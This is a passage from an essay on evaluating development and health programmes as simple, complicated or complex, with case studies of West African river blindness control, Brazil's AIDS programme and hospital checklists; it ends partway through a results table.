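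Mowles instead proposes studying how people in a programme talk, use power and change their minds, and including the evaluator in the study. This could explain why families turned away the vaccinators, but it could not show how many cases of measles the programme prevented. Mowles asks evaluators to be humbler about such claims and to treat any generalisation from a success as probabilistic, which careful users of trials would already accept.

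Williams had argued the opposite three years earlier. In the Cynefin Company's *More ways of using Cynefin in evaluation* (2011), he complained that evaluators had a strong tendency to treat everything as complex, which he called "both incorrect and wasteful". He argued that most evaluations cover a mixture of aspects, and that methods for complex ones generally take far more time and money. Sorting these aspects let him use cheap, reliable methods where they were good enough and expensive ones only where he needed them. He granted that the chemistry of a cake is complicated and perhaps complex, but said that a recipe lets the cook ignore it and succeed most of the time.

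Williams gives no figures, but Bicket and colleagues support his premise. They describe some of the more sophisticated methods as quite expensive because of the time, specialist skills, software and data they need. The savings from sorting depend on how often evaluators classify aspects correctly. If they wrongly call an aspect simple, they may save on interviews but miss a feedback loop that ruins the programme.

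The suspicion about motives is harder to answer, because evaluators classify the problems themselves and have an interest in the result. That interest can favor either label, since a firm that sells trials gains from "simple" and one that sells workshops gains from "complex". Williams reported errors in both directions. In the closing post of his series for the Cynefin Company, he wrote that clients were asking many evaluators to handle complex aspects with tools suited mainly to simpler ones.

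### Labels that follow distance

In his workshops, Williams asked people to write aspects of a situation on sticky notes and place them in Cynefin's domains. They often put the early steps of a change in the simple domain, the middle steps in the complicated one and the long-term results in the complex one. He thought they had merely folded a left-to-right results chain back on itself, and he doubted that they would learn anything new from it. He called this a puzzle and asked his readers how to move people beyond it.

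One possible explanation is that later results in a chain are less certain because more has to go right before them, even if each link is as dependable as a recipe. In the maize programme, the chance that everything has gone to plan is 0.8 after the first link, 0.4 after the second and 0.16 after the third. People who treat uncertainty as the sign of complexity will therefore label distant results complex, whatever produces them. USAID's question about certainty can lead to the same mistake.

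A late step in a causal chain need not be more complex than an early one. Fewer deaths from house fires is the last step in the smoke-alarm chain, but an alarm that wakes a family this year will wake one next year in much the same way. Winning the trust of a suspicious village may be the first step of a vaccination programme, and each visit can change how the village receives the next. To avoid confusing a step's position with its complexity, an evaluator can suppose that all the earlier steps have succeeded and then ask whether the remaining link would work the same way again.

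Rogers, Williams, USAID, and Bicket and colleagues all recommend some form of classification, but none reports testing whether evaluators working separately would classify the same aspects of a situation the same way. Williams comes closest, with an anecdote about a workshop in Scotland on health care for isolated older people in rural areas. Two senior experts there classified the same aspect differently, one as complicated and the other as complex. When they discussed it, they found that they had understood the situation differently and were managing it in conflicting ways, and they settled the matter within ten minutes. Williams counts this as a success for Cynefin, but evaluators working separately would not have had that discussion.

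A proper test would also have to account for chance agreement. Suppose two evaluators each label 60 of 100 aspects complicated, 20 simple and 20 complex. If they assigned those labels at random, they would still agree on about 44 aspects (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44). Agreement on 60 would therefore be only 16 more than expected by chance, out of a possible 56.

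## River blindness control in West Africa

Rogers used the Onchocerciasis Control Programme, which ran in West Africa from 1974 to 2002, as an example of a programme that is complicated but not complex. It involved eleven governments, four international sponsors and many companies and charities. Rogers argued that having so many partners made the programme hard to organise but not hard to understand, because scientists knew which worm caused river blindness and how to interrupt its life cycle, and the partners had agreed on one overall plan.

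### From the river to the eye

Onchocerciasis, or river blindness, is an infection with the worm *Onchocerca volvulus*. Adult worms live in lumps under the skin, where the females produce microscopic young called microfilariae. Adults live for about 10 to 15 years and microfilariae for 12 to 15 months, according to *Impact assessment of onchocerciasis through lymphatic filariasis transmission assessment surveys*. The microfilariae travel through the body, and most of the harm comes from inflammation around the ones that die. In the eye, this inflammation damages the cornea, the clear front surface. The damage is reversible at first, but without treatment the cornea can cloud over permanently.

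The worm needs a blackfly to spread between people. When a fly bites an infected person, it takes up microfilariae, some of which grow inside it into infective larvae that it passes on when it bites again. Blackflies breed in fast-flowing rivers, so people living near the rivers suffered most. *Empowering communities in combating river blindness and the role of NGOs* describes savannah communities where virtually everyone aged 40 to 50 was blind or had severely impaired sight, and where people often abandoned whole regions. This description probably fits only the worst places. In 14 heavily infected villages in Guinea, a survey cited in *Neglected tropical diseases in Republic of Guinea* found 65 per cent of people infected and 6.5 per cent blind.

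In 1974 doctors had no drug they could safely give to whole villages, so the programme attacked the flies. Every week, helicopters and planes dropped insecticide on the breeding sites to kill the larvae before they could become flies. The results chain runs:

money, aircraft and insecticide → weekly spraying → fewer blackflies → fewer infective bites → fewer living worms → fewer microfilariae → fewer people going blind

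The programme had an indicator for each result after the spraying itself:

| Link | Indicator | How staff measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer blackflies | Annual biting rate: the bites a person by the river would receive in a year | Catchers sat by the river and collected the flies that landed on them |
| Fewer infective bites | Annual transmission potential: the infective larvae that person would receive in a year | Staff examined the captured flies under a microscope |
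| Fewer living worms | Prevalence: the share of people with microfilariae in their skin | Staff took tiny skin samples, called snips, from villagers |
| Fewer microfilariae | Community microfilarial load: a village average of microfilariae per snip | Staff counted the microfilariae in the same snips |
| Fewer people going blind | New and existing eye damage | Staff examined villagers' eyes |

In his 1989 thesis, the epidemiologist Jan Remme reported on every step in the sequence after 11 years of spraying: biting rates, transmission potential, infection and eye damage. If blindness had not fallen, the programme could have used these measurements to find which step had failed.

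### Why the spraying had to outlast the worm

Killing flies does nothing to the worms already inside people. If spraying stops while those worms are still alive, returning flies can pick up their microfilariae and spread the infection again. The programme therefore had to keep spraying until nearly all the adult worms had died of old age.

A simplified calculation shows how this affects an evaluation. Suppose every worm lives for 12 years, the worms' ages are evenly and independently spread when spraying starts, and nobody picks up new worms. A person counts as infected until their last worm dies.

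| Years of spraying | Worms still alive | People who began with 10 worms and are still infected | People who began with 2 worms and are still infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 50% | 99.9% | 75% |
| 9 | 25% | 94% | 44% |
| 11 | 8% | 58% | 16% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After six years, half the worms in a heavily infected village would be dead, but an evaluator who measured only prevalence would find almost no change. Measuring the average parasite load would show progress much sooner. Prevalence falls late and then quickly, and it falls later in places that started with more worms. After three years, which is about as long as many programmes get, an evaluator could have concluded that the spraying had failed even though every step in the causal chain was working as planned.

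### What the surveys found

Côte d'Ivoire shows the same gap between the two indicators. *Update on the current status of onchocerciasis in Côte d’Ivoire* reports that after more than ten years of spraying, prevalence had fallen from 43.1 to 13.9 per cent and the average load from 9.24 to 0.44 microfilariae per snip. These are drops of 68 and 95 per cent. The load matters more for eyesight because dying microfilariae damage the eye. But prevalence was still above 10 per cent in six of the eight districts that staff surveyed after spraying ended there in 1991.

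Three villages in the Mô river basin in Togo did better. *Onchocerca volvulus-specific antibody and cellular responses in onchocerciasis patients* reports that between 1976 and 2000, prevalence fell from 63.5 to 7.5 per cent in Bouzalo, from 53.4 per cent to zero in Kemeni and from 75.3 to 1.4 per cent in Sagbadai. These declines can't be attributed to spraying alone, because people there also began receiving the drug ivermectin in 1988.

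Remme, De Sole and van Oortmarssen (1990), in *The predicted and observed decline in onchocerciasis infection*, came closer to isolating the effect of spraying. They used repeated skin-snip surveys from 55 villages in the centre of the programme area, where fly control had worked well for 12 to 14 years. The programme added ivermectin only near the end of this period. They followed groups of adults over time and compared their infection trends with those predicted by a mathematical model of the worm and its human host.

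One of those predictions was that the decline would depend on how heavily infected a place was at the start, as in the simplified calculation above. The programme's long run of surveys confirmed this, according to *Progress towards onchocerciasis elimination in the participating countries*, a later analysis of the drug programme in other African countries. This is better evidence than a fall in infection alone, because many things could reduce infection in a region, but few would do so at the pace at which old worms die, with the slowest decline in the most heavily infected villages.

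### What would have happened anyway

The model forecast what should happen if spraying stopped transmission. A good match with the observed results therefore supports the causal path, but it does not establish the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without spraying. The programme had no randomly chosen untreated rivers for comparison. Its evaluators mostly compared each place with its own past, thereby assuming that infection would otherwise have stayed at about its old level.

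The assumption is reasonable for this disease. Infection changes slowly because the worm lives for more than a decade, and no other effective treatment existed that could explain a steep decline. The most obvious alternative explanation is the long Sahel drought of the 1970s and 1980s, which may have dried up some blackfly breeding sites.

Places that the programme reached late offer a rough check. In Guinea, where spraying did not begin until 1987, more than 60 per cent of people in the north-east were still infected in the 1980s. *Impact of ivermectin and vector control on onchocerciasis transmission in Togo* found that biting and transmission fell to very low levels in most of Togo's river basins but by less in a few, where the programme kept spraying until 2007. These comparisons are only suggestive, since basins where flies are hard to kill may differ in other ways too.

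Estimates of blindness averted depend much more heavily on the assumed counterfactual. The World Health Organization (WHO), one of the sponsors, has long credited the programme with preventing about 600,000 cases. Prevented cases cannot be counted, so an estimate has to assume that earlier rates of blindness would have continued, and the result depends greatly on which rate is used. Applying the 6.5 per cent from the 14 Guinean villages to all 30 million people whom the programme protected would give almost two million blind people, which is far too many because those villages were among the worst affected. WHO's figure corresponds to 2 per cent of the protected population, which is at least plausible.

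The programme's cost is easier to establish. *Review of the National Program for Onchocerciasis Control*, a history of control efforts that focuses on the Democratic Republic of the Congo, puts it at about US$550 million, or less than a dollar a year for each person protected. That is consistent with dividing the total by 30 million people and 28 years, which gives about 65 cents. If WHO's estimate of blindness is right, the programme spent roughly $900 for each case it prevented. It also made land usable again, and by 2002 people had reclaimed 25 million hectares for farming, according to *Reaching the last mile*, which reports that the disease was no longer a public health problem in any participating country except Sierra Leone, where a civil war had interrupted the work.

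### Whether it was really only complicated

The programme began in seven countries and later expanded south and west into four more because infected areas outside its borders threatened its results (Fobi, Yameogo and colleagues, 2015, *Managing the Fight against Onchocerciasis in Africa*). Blackflies can travel long distances on the wind, and they were returning to rivers that the programme had already cleared. The original boundary was in the wrong place, and the remedy was to spray a larger area in the same way.

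Because of the returning flies, the number of governments complicated evaluation as well as logistics. If flies from Guinea reinfest Mali, Mali's results depend partly on spraying in Guinea. Adding up the national figures still gives the right total for the region, but an evaluator who credited each government with the decline inside its own borders would misjudge how much each had contributed.

Insecticide resistance is harder to reconcile with the label. By the early 1980s some blackflies in Côte d'Ivoire could survive temephos, the programme's main insecticide. Spraying had killed the susceptible flies and left the resistant ones to breed, which made further spraying less effective. Rogers counts such feedback loops as a complex aspect. But entomologists knew this one well from the use of DDT against malaria mosquitoes, and they knew how to respond. The programme switched between several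 insecticides, so that flies resistant to one would die from another.

The results chain leaves out a feedback loop in how the disease spreads. Infected people infect flies, which infect more people, so a fall in infection causes a further fall in transmission. The loop also has a threshold, at an average of one new worm per worm. Suppose each worm gives rise on average to 1.2 new worms over its lifetime. After five generations, there will be about two and a half times as many worms. If fly control lowers the average to 0.8, only about a third of the worms will be left after five generations. Cutting transmission by a third therefore turns growth into decline, which is the kind of disproportionate effect that Rogers classifies as complex.

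By her own definition, river blindness control had at least two complex aspects, but her label still fits what happened better than her definition does. Both loops kept the same structure from year to year, so specialists could describe them and roughly predict their behaviour. Kurtz and Snowden would therefore place such loops on the ordered side of Cynefin. The results chain was also good enough for most of the programme's purposes, because falling infection only reinforced the effect that the chain already showed.

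A causal chain that ends with fewer people going blind was not enough for deciding when to stop, because it does not show how much infection can remain before the disease comes back. Evaluators need a model that includes the loop of transmission between people and blackflies, and these models are less dependable when infection is close to that threshold. When researchers simulated two areas of Mali and Senegal after mass drug treatment had ended, two leading models matched the earlier decline, but one predicted that the disease would return in some of the most heavily bitten communities and the other never predicted a return.

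Ivermectin changed the strategy more than anything else. Its manufacturer, Merck, offered it free in 1987, and the programme added it to spraying two years later. Because the drug kills microfilariae, it could protect people's eyes within months, although it leaves most adult worms alive. Spraying protected eyes only as the adult worms aged. The faster protection mattered in Mali, where a 1987 study found communities still at risk of blindness after 12 years of fly control. The programme then combined the two methods where spraying had worked poorly, and relied on ivermectin alone in most of the areas it had added later.

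The 1974 plan could not have included ivermectin. The drug later gave the programme a second causal path to the same outcome, a feature Rogers would call complicated, but staff could still judge the results with the same skin snips and eye examinations.

Ivermectin eventually changed the programme's goal. The programme had aimed to control the disease as a public health problem, not to eliminate the worm, and experts doubted that the drug could eliminate it in Africa, where blackflies transmit it very efficiently. *Feasibility of Onchocerciasis Elimination with Ivermectin Treatment in Endemic Foci in Africa* (Diawara, Traoré and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of this in three heavily infected areas of Mali and Senegal after 15 to 17 years of treatment. Researchers examined 17,801 people in 126 villages to find out whether treatment could safely stop. A follow-up, *Proof-of-Principle of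 Onchocerciasis Elimination with Ivermectin Treatment in Endemic Foci in Africa* (Traore, Sarr and colleagues, 2012), covers 29,753 people and 492,600 blackflies, up to five years after the last treatment, and presents the results as proof that elimination was possible.

Anyone could have specified elimination as a goal in 1974, and the baseline surveys from the 1970s remained useful for measuring it. It is a little like an emergent outcome, because it became a realistic aim only through the work. But evaluators just had to move the target on an existing scale, which is much easier than identifying a programme's purpose partway through.

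### One country verified, nine still treating

On 30 January 2025 WHO verified Niger as the first African country to eliminate river blindness, and the fifth in the world after Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico and Guatemala. Prevalence in Niger had fallen from about 60 per cent to 0.02 per cent, according to the WHO announcement in allAfrica's *Niger*.

Niger also helps to separate the effects of spraying from those of the drug. Spraying there ended in 1989, and mass treatment with ivermectin, aimed at a different worm disease, began only in 2008. *Refocusing vector assessment towards the elimination of onchocerciasis from Africa* reports that transmission potential stayed below 100 infective larvae a year from 1981 to 1991, a level that experts thought low enough to prevent serious disease. Spraying had therefore achieved most of the reduction in transmission before mass treatment began, although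 WHO credits the combination with ending transmission.

Senegal is likely to be next. It stopped mass treatment in 2023. According to the Mectizan Donation Program (2026), which supplies the donated ivermectin, Senegal's expert committee confirmed in August 2026 that three years of surveillance had shown that transmission was interrupted. The government plans to send its evidence to WHO by December 2026.

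The other nine countries of the old programme all still needed mass treatment in 2024. About 65 million people lived in areas requiring it, 22.6 million of them in Côte d'Ivoire, according to the national figures in WHO's *Elimination of human onchocerciasis* (2025). These totals include some people outside the zones where flies transmit the worm, and they reflect a stricter goal than the programme's goal in 2002. Even so, they rule out the stronger claim, in the Congolese review that gives the programme's cost, that the programme had stopped transmission in every participating country.

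It is harder to tell from this record whether one success makes the next more likely. Niger, at the dry north-eastern edge of the programme area, was a fairly easy case. *Successful completion of onchocerciasis elimination mapping (OEM) in Niger, West Africa* (Adamou, Boakye and colleagues, 2023) reports that a check of 35 villages where transmission still seemed possible found no sites where blackflies could breed. Côte d'Ivoire has far more people to treat, and infection there persisted after spraying. The countries also depend on one another. WHO's *Global Onchocerciasis Network for Elimination (GONE)* explains that WHO accepts that a country has eliminated the disease only if transmission has stopped in the areas immediately around it.

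Lack of money may now be a bigger obstacle than any gap in the science. WHO warned in a November 2026 report, summarised by allAfrica (2026), that sudden aid cuts had disrupted mass treatment, surveillance and insect control for neglected tropical diseases, which include river blindness. Coverage was already low in Sierra Leone, which treated only 6 per cent of the people who needed ivermectin in 2024. Where infection is still above the threshold, missed rounds of treatment can allow it to build up again.

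## Brazil's response to AIDS

Glouberman and Zimmerman used Brazil's AIDS programme to show what a country can achieve by treating a problem as complex rather than complicated. Unlike the river blindness programme, Brazil's did not begin with a plan that all its partners accepted. Activists, state health departments, the national government, the World Bank and drug companies shaped it, often while arguing with one another.

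HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, spreads through sex, shared needles and infected blood, and from mother to child. It slowly destroys the immune system. Without treatment, people typically develop AIDS about ten years after infection, and illnesses that a healthy body would fight off can then kill them. Antiretroviral drugs stop the virus multiplying but do not remove it, so patients must keep taking them. The early drug AZT did little by itself, but drug combinations, which became available in 1996, kept people alive for years.

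### Two sets of questions

Glouberman and Zimmerman argue that AIDS in a poor country looks hopeless if experts treat it as complicated. The drugs cost too much and patients who cannot read will not manage them, so the government should concentrate on prevention and accept that most people who already have the virus will die. They attribute this view to the World Bank, which wrote in 1997 that the drugs were unaffordable for poor countries and too demanding for their clinics. They then list the questions that each approach would ask, which in shortened form are:

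| Subject | If the problem is complicated | If the problem is complex |
|---|---|---|
| Drug costs | Whom can we afford to treat? | How can we cut costs enough to treat everyone who needs it? |
| Patients who cannot read | What staff would we need to make sure they take the drugs? | How can we explain the routine to them, and which charities could supply food to take with the pills? |
| Prevention | Should we spend our limited money on prevention or on treatment? | How can we meet our prevention goals while treating everyone who is infected? |
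| Organisation | What infrastructure do we need, and what do we cut to pay for it? | Which networks and skills already exist, and how can we strengthen them? |

Brazilian nurses drew a sun or moon to show patients when to take a pill, and drew food on the labels of pills that patients had to take with a meal. In São Paulo, 70 per cent of patients kept to the routine at least 80 per cent of the time, the same share as in San Diego.

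Glouberman and Zimmerman call these questions hypothetical and say only that Brazil recognised the complexity "implicitly". They do not show that any Brazilian official asked the questions on the right or thought in those terms, but they needed only an illustration for their argument about Medicare.

The questions on the right are also not clearly about complexity. The main difference between the columns is that the questions on the left assume a fixed budget and health system, while those on the right are about ways to change them, which is also possible with a complicated problem. For example, an engineer could ask how to make a drug more cheaply, and the people who planned the moon landings did not begin by asking how far into space they could afford to go.

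### How the programme grew

Doctors diagnosed Brazil's first AIDS cases in 1982, towards the end of a military dictatorship. *A Critical Analysis of the Brazilian Response to HIV/AIDS* (Berkman, Garcia and colleagues, 2005) traces the country's response back to the campaign for democracy. A movement of health workers, academics, trade unions and churches was demanding public health care for everyone. When opposition parties won the first state elections, some members of the movement took senior posts in São Paulo's health department. In 1983, after gay activists demanded action, the department founded the country's first government AIDS programme. Eleven states had programmes by 1985, but the national government was slow to respond.

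The 1988 constitution made health care a right, and activists used it in court to win free tests for drug resistance and a longer list of free drugs. São Paulo had begun giving away small quantities of AZT in the late 1980s. According to *HIV/AIDS in Brazil*, a Harvard teaching case by Arnquist, Ellner and Weintraub (2011), other states copied São Paulo, the national health ministry followed in 1991, and in 1996 Brazil became the first developing country to offer publicly funded antiretroviral treatment to everyone with HIV.

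Brazil asked the World Bank for help in 1992. During the negotiations the Bank demanded that Brazil stop giving away AZT. Brazil refused but still received a loan of US$160 million, to which it added US$90 million of its own. By 2010 the Bank had lent almost US$500 million through four loans (World Bank 2010). These loans weaken Glouberman and Zimmerman's contrast, because the institution they present as treating the problem as complicated was also paying for part of the programme they call complex.

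To make treatment affordable, Brazil began manufacturing generic versions of the drugs in 1994. By 2000 it was producing eight of the twelve it needed, and a year's treatment cost at least 65 per cent less than the US$12,000 it cost in the United States. For drugs still under patent, the government could threaten to issue a compulsory licence, which lets a manufacturer copy a drug without the patent holder's consent. The threat was credible because Brazil had factories that could make the copies. The United States took legal action over Brazil's approach to patents but dropped it in 2001.

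### Planned and unplanned parts

Much of the work followed a conventional plan. In the World Bank's *Brasil Primeiro e Segundo Projetos de Controle de AIDS e DST* (2004), the Bank's evaluation department compared the first loan's targets with its results:

| Part of the first loan project | Planned | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and counselling centres | 125 | 104 |
| Health workers trained | 7,000 | 21,600 |
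| Projects run by non-governmental groups | 261 | 584 |
| Spending on surveillance, research and evaluation | The full budget | 46 per cent of the budget |

An evaluator could list the first three rows as outputs in a results chain. Nobody planned the spread of free AZT from one state to the whole country, or the lawsuits that added drugs to the list. Needle exchange, swapping used needles for clean ones, also developed through conflict. Health officials in the city of Santos were threatened with prison when they tried to introduce it. The health and justice ministries then negotiated a common policy, the Bank's loan supported pilot schemes, and in 1998 São Paulo state authorised its health department to distribute clean needles. Other states passed similar laws, and eventually the national drug law changed.

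These were mostly new methods rather than emergent outcomes in Rogers's sense, because everyone had wanted fewer infections and deaths from the start. The programme's effect on other countries is a better example of an emergent outcome. In a news release from Brown University (2009), the health scholar Sofia Gruskin credited Brazil with forcing more openness about drug prices worldwide. The officials who first handed out AZT in São Paulo could hardly have measured a baseline for that openness.

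### The feedback loops

The best-known loop connects treatment with prevention. People have little reason to take an HIV test if a positive result brings only stigma. Free treatment gives them a reason, and clinic staff can then advise them on how to avoid passing on the virus. Berkman and colleagues say that free AZT encouraged people at risk to get tested and doctors to report cases, which improved surveillance and prevention.

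This loop was probably weaker than the story suggests. Free treatment may well have led more people to get tested, but World Bank evaluators found that use of testing services was still modest several years after combination treatment became free, and that most of the estimated 600,000 Brazilians living with HIV in 2000 did not know they had it.

A second loop connected activists and government. Activists pressed for a programme, which then paid activist groups to do prevention work. The money helped more groups form and press for more. Arnquist and colleagues report that the number of AIDS organisations rose from fewer than 50 in the 1980s to more than 500 by 2000. The money could also weaken the pressure, because a group that depends on government contracts may hesitate to criticise the government. Berkman and colleagues mention this worry but think the funding clearly helped the programme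 reach vulnerable people.

Drug prices may have formed a third loop, since cheaper drugs let the government treat more people, and a larger programme gave manufacturers more reason to negotiate. Berkman and colleagues say that local production pushed prices down and made universal treatment affordable, but they do not say that growth in the number of patients reduced prices further.

The first loop also affects the evaluator's data. If free treatment leads doctors to report more AIDS cases, the number of reported cases can rise because the programme is working. An evaluator who treated that number as a simple measure of harm could mistake better reporting for a worsening epidemic.

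### The forecast of 1.2 million

The figure people cite most often for Brazil's success comes from a World Bank forecast that 1.2 million Brazilians would have HIV by 2000. Later estimates for that year were about half as high. Glouberman and Zimmerman give 0.5 million and say that Brazil "falsified" the prediction. *Infectology Society points out ''errors'' in Aids projections* (2004), from Brazil's public broadcaster EBC, reports that the president of the country's infectious-disease society also compared the forecast with the later estimate and credited the national AIDS programme with controlling the epidemic.

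Attributing the gap to the programme treats the forecast as a counterfactual. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the forecast assumed, and accounts of the forecast differ. EBC dates it to the 1980s, Berkman and colleagues to 1990, and Arnquist and colleagues to the early 1990s. According to Berkman and colleagues, the analysts expected 1.2 million infections unless Brazil mounted an effective national response. Glouberman and Zimmerman describe a prediction that Brazil lacked the resources to resist the virus.

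If the forecast described what would happen without a national response, Brazil did not disprove it, because the country mounted a response and nobody could observe the alternative. If it predicted what would actually happen, it was wrong, but the analysts could have misjudged the programme, how fast the virus spread or how many people already had it.

The 1992 figure for HIV infections in Brazil was probably too high. World Bank evaluators cite a Pan American Health Organization estimate that 750,000 Brazilians had HIV that year, against 600,000 in 2000. For the total to fall by 150,000, deaths would have had to exceed new infections by that many. Yet Brazil had recorded only 110,651 AIDS deaths in the whole epidemic by March 2002, so unless many deaths went unrecorded, the total could not have fallen that far even with no new infections.

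Suppose the analysts had started from a figure of about 750,000 for 1992. Growth from there to 1.2 million in 2000 is about 6 per cent a year. If the true number in 1992 was 375,000, the same growth would have produced 600,000 by 2000. The forecast would then have been twice the actual number even if the programme had prevented no infections.

Errors in the growth rate matter just as much over a long period. Over ten years, an epidemic quadruples if it grows by 15 per cent a year but only doubles if it grows by 7 per cent. In 1990, analysts had little basis for choosing between such rates in Brazil, where surveillance was weak and people might change their behaviour as they saw friends fall ill. River blindness was easier to forecast because forecasters could rely on the lifespan of the worm that causes it.

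The later estimates are uncertain too. While preparing a third loan, Bank staff put the number of infected Brazilians at 800,000 in 2002. That would be a rise of a third in two years, when most accounts describe the epidemic as stable by then, so at least one of the estimates was probably far off. Arnquist and colleagues give 630,000 for 2009. Counts of people living with HIV also depend on both prevention and survival, because patients whom the drugs keep alive stay in the count. Better treatment would therefore narrow the gap between forecast and outcome and hide some of the success of prevention.

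Glouberman and Zimmerman's claim that complex problems are hard to predict also weakens their own argument. If the claim is true of AIDS, a forecast made about ten years ahead is a poor guide to what would have happened without the programme, and a better result than forecast is weak evidence that the programme worked.

### Other comparisons

Glouberman and Zimmerman also compare Brazil with South Africa. They say that Brazil had far more infection in the 1980s, but that by 2000 South Africa's rate was 25 per cent and Brazil's was 0.6 per cent. The South African government's slowness to work with its own activists may help explain the gap, but the two countries also differed in many other ways.

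Stillwaggon, in *Complexity, cofactors, and the failure of AIDS policy in Africa*, argues that small differences at the start of an epidemic can make it develop very differently in two countries. She also criticises models that assume the same risk of infection per sexual contact everywhere. Malaria, parasitic worms and malnutrition can increase the amount of virus in an infected person's body, which makes them more likely to pass it on, and these conditions are much more common in parts of Africa than elsewhere. South Africa's epidemic therefore cannot simply be taken as what would have happened in Brazil without an AIDS programme. Her evidence concerns sub-Saharan Africa in general, however, so it does not show how much of South Africa's epidemic these conditions explain.

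Estimates of how many infections Brazil prevented depend largely on which country it is compared with. Brazil seems to have avoided a catastrophe when compared with South Africa. However, Arnquist and colleagues write that by 2000 its epidemic resembled those of the United States and Western Europe, with infection concentrated in groups such as gay men, sex workers and people who injected drugs. Next to the United States, Brazil had a fairly typical epidemic, which would still be an achievement for a much poorer country but does not suggest that it prevented 600,000 infections.

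In a later case study, the World Bank (2005) addressed a narrower question. It aimed to measure its own impact against "the counterfactual of no Bank assistance". Without the Bank, Brazil would still have had an AIDS programme. The first loan project covered about a third of public spending on HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases, not counting drugs, and the second about a tenth. Even if the whole gap between forecast and outcome were real, the Bank's assistance could account for only part of it.

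Its evaluators had already said that they could not judge whether the first loan had reduced infection, because they lacked adequate baseline measurements, although the plan had included surveillance and evaluation. They added that the missing data made it hard even to model the epidemic. They were encouraged that condom sales rose from 70 million in 1993 to 228 million in 1997, and that the share of men who said they always used condoms rose from 25 to 35 per cent between 1993 and 1996. But condom use might have risen anyway as people learned about AIDS.

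Complexity did not cause this gap in the evidence. The first loan gave money directly to 43 of about 5,000 municipalities, and the second extended this to 150. Evaluators could have tested the same high-risk groups every two years in places that joined early and places that joined late, and compared the trends. Officials chose the first municipalities partly for their need and capacity, and national campaigns reached everyone, so the comparison would have been imperfect, but it would still have been better evidence than the forecast.

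### What a results chain would have shown

For treatment alone, a results chain works well:

money and factories → drugs in clinics → patients take them → less virus in the body → fewer deaths

Clinical trials had already shown that antiretroviral drugs prolong life, so evaluators mainly needed to check that patients received and took them. About 93,500 people were on treatment in 2000 and 140,000 in 2003. Only an estimated 6 per cent of infections were resistant to the drugs, which suggests that most patients were taking them properly. AIDS deaths fell from a peak of 12 per 100,000 people in 1995 to 6.3 in 2000.

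The timing makes it unlikely that something other than treatment reduced deaths. If deaths had fallen because fewer people were falling ill, new AIDS diagnoses should have fallen first, but they kept rising until 1998. Better reporting may explain part of that rise, but most people who developed AIDS in the late 1990s had caught the virus in the late 1980s, when it was still spreading quickly. The evidence that Brazil's programme saved lives through treatment is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it prevented infections.

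The same delay makes it hard to credit prevention with the later fall in diagnoses, from 18.2 per 100,000 in 1998 to 12 in 2002. Those cases mostly reflect infections from about 1988 to 1992, before the first loan took effect. Earlier prevention by states and activists may have contributed to the fall, and so may drugs that delayed the onset of AIDS.

The chain would not explain why the drugs were affordable. It begins with money and factories, but the price depended on patent law, bargaining and a government that activists could take to court. An official who copied the chain in a country without these conditions might run out of money at the first step. The chain would also leave out any infections that treatment prevented, either by encouraging more people to get tested or by reducing the amount of virus in patients, which made them less likely to pass it on.

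### Whether Brazil supports the category

Parts of Brazil's programme were complex by Rogers's definition, because activists and government changed each other's behaviour and the effect on world drug prices emerged as the programme went on. Classifying them as complex is useful because an evaluator then looks at the bargaining and the court cases, which a causal chain from drugs to survival would leave out.

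Glouberman and Zimmerman's own test is whether one success makes the next more likely, and Brazil's record on it is mixed. Free AZT and needle exchange both spread from São Paulo to other states, much as engineers reuse a rocket design that has flown. But the World Bank's *Brazil* (2016) rated the outcomes of a later AIDS project unsatisfactory, after the Bank's evaluators had judged those of the first two satisfactory. One of its lessons was that handing responsibility to local governments requires heavy investment in their capacity. The later project had a different task, making the programme work through thousands of local authorities, so its rating may not show that earlier success failed to carry over.

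Arnquist and colleagues report a similar contrast within the country. Between 1997 and 2007, new AIDS cases fell in São Paulo and other large cities but nearly doubled in small ones, from 4.4 to 8.2 per 100,000. The transfer of power to states and cities began only around 2003, so, given the ten-year delay, it cannot explain most of the rise. The virus may have reached small towns later, where activists and health services were weakest. Berkman and colleagues warn other countries against copying Brazil's programme, because it depended on Brazil's own history and institutions.

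Glouberman and Zimmerman make the stronger claim that Brazil succeeded *because* it approached AIDS as a complex problem. Their case study illustrates what a complex programme looks like, but it does not establish that claim. They chose a country that was already famous for its success, inferred how it had thought about the problem from what it did, and did not look for governments that improvised in the same way and failed. Brazil also did much that they would call complicated, including training 21,600 health workers, building laboratories and manufacturing drugs.

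## Checklists in hospitals

Hospital checklists have had mixed results, even though a checklist is about as close to a recipe as hospital medicine gets. It fits on one page, costs almost nothing to print and lists steps that staff already know how to carry out, so one would expect a checklist that works in one hospital to work in the next. Of four large studies published between 2006 and 2014, two reported large benefits. The other two followed checklists across a whole health system, and their evaluators found little or no improvement that they could credit to the checklists.

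### Four studies

Two of the studies concerned central venous catheters, narrow tubes that doctors insert into a large vein to deliver drugs and fluids. They can also let bacteria into the blood. In Michigan, a team from Johns Hopkins University and the state's hospital association asked intensive-care units to follow five practices: wash hands, clean the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, use full sterile coverings, prefer the vein under the collarbone, and remove catheters no longer needed. A nurse watched each insertion, recorded the steps on a checklist and stopped any doctor who missed one. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) compared infection rates before and after the program began.

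From 2009 to 2011, England's National Patient Safety Agency copied the project under the name Matching Michigan. Almost every intensive-care unit in the country took part, but they joined in four groups, one after another, so evaluators could compare units in the programme with units still waiting.

The other two studies were about surgery. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, and the team pauses to go through them before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested it in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to a rural district of Tanzania. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) studied what happened when the provincial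 government made hospitals report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist.

| Study | Comparison | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, catheters | The same units before and after | 103 units | Mean rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days |
| Matching Michigan, catheters | Units in the programme and units still waiting | 215 units, 196 of them for adults | Adult rate fell from 3.7 to 1.48, but waiting units improved as fast |
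| WHO, surgery | The same hospitals before and after | 8 hospitals, 7,688 patients | Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, complications from 11 to 7 per cent |
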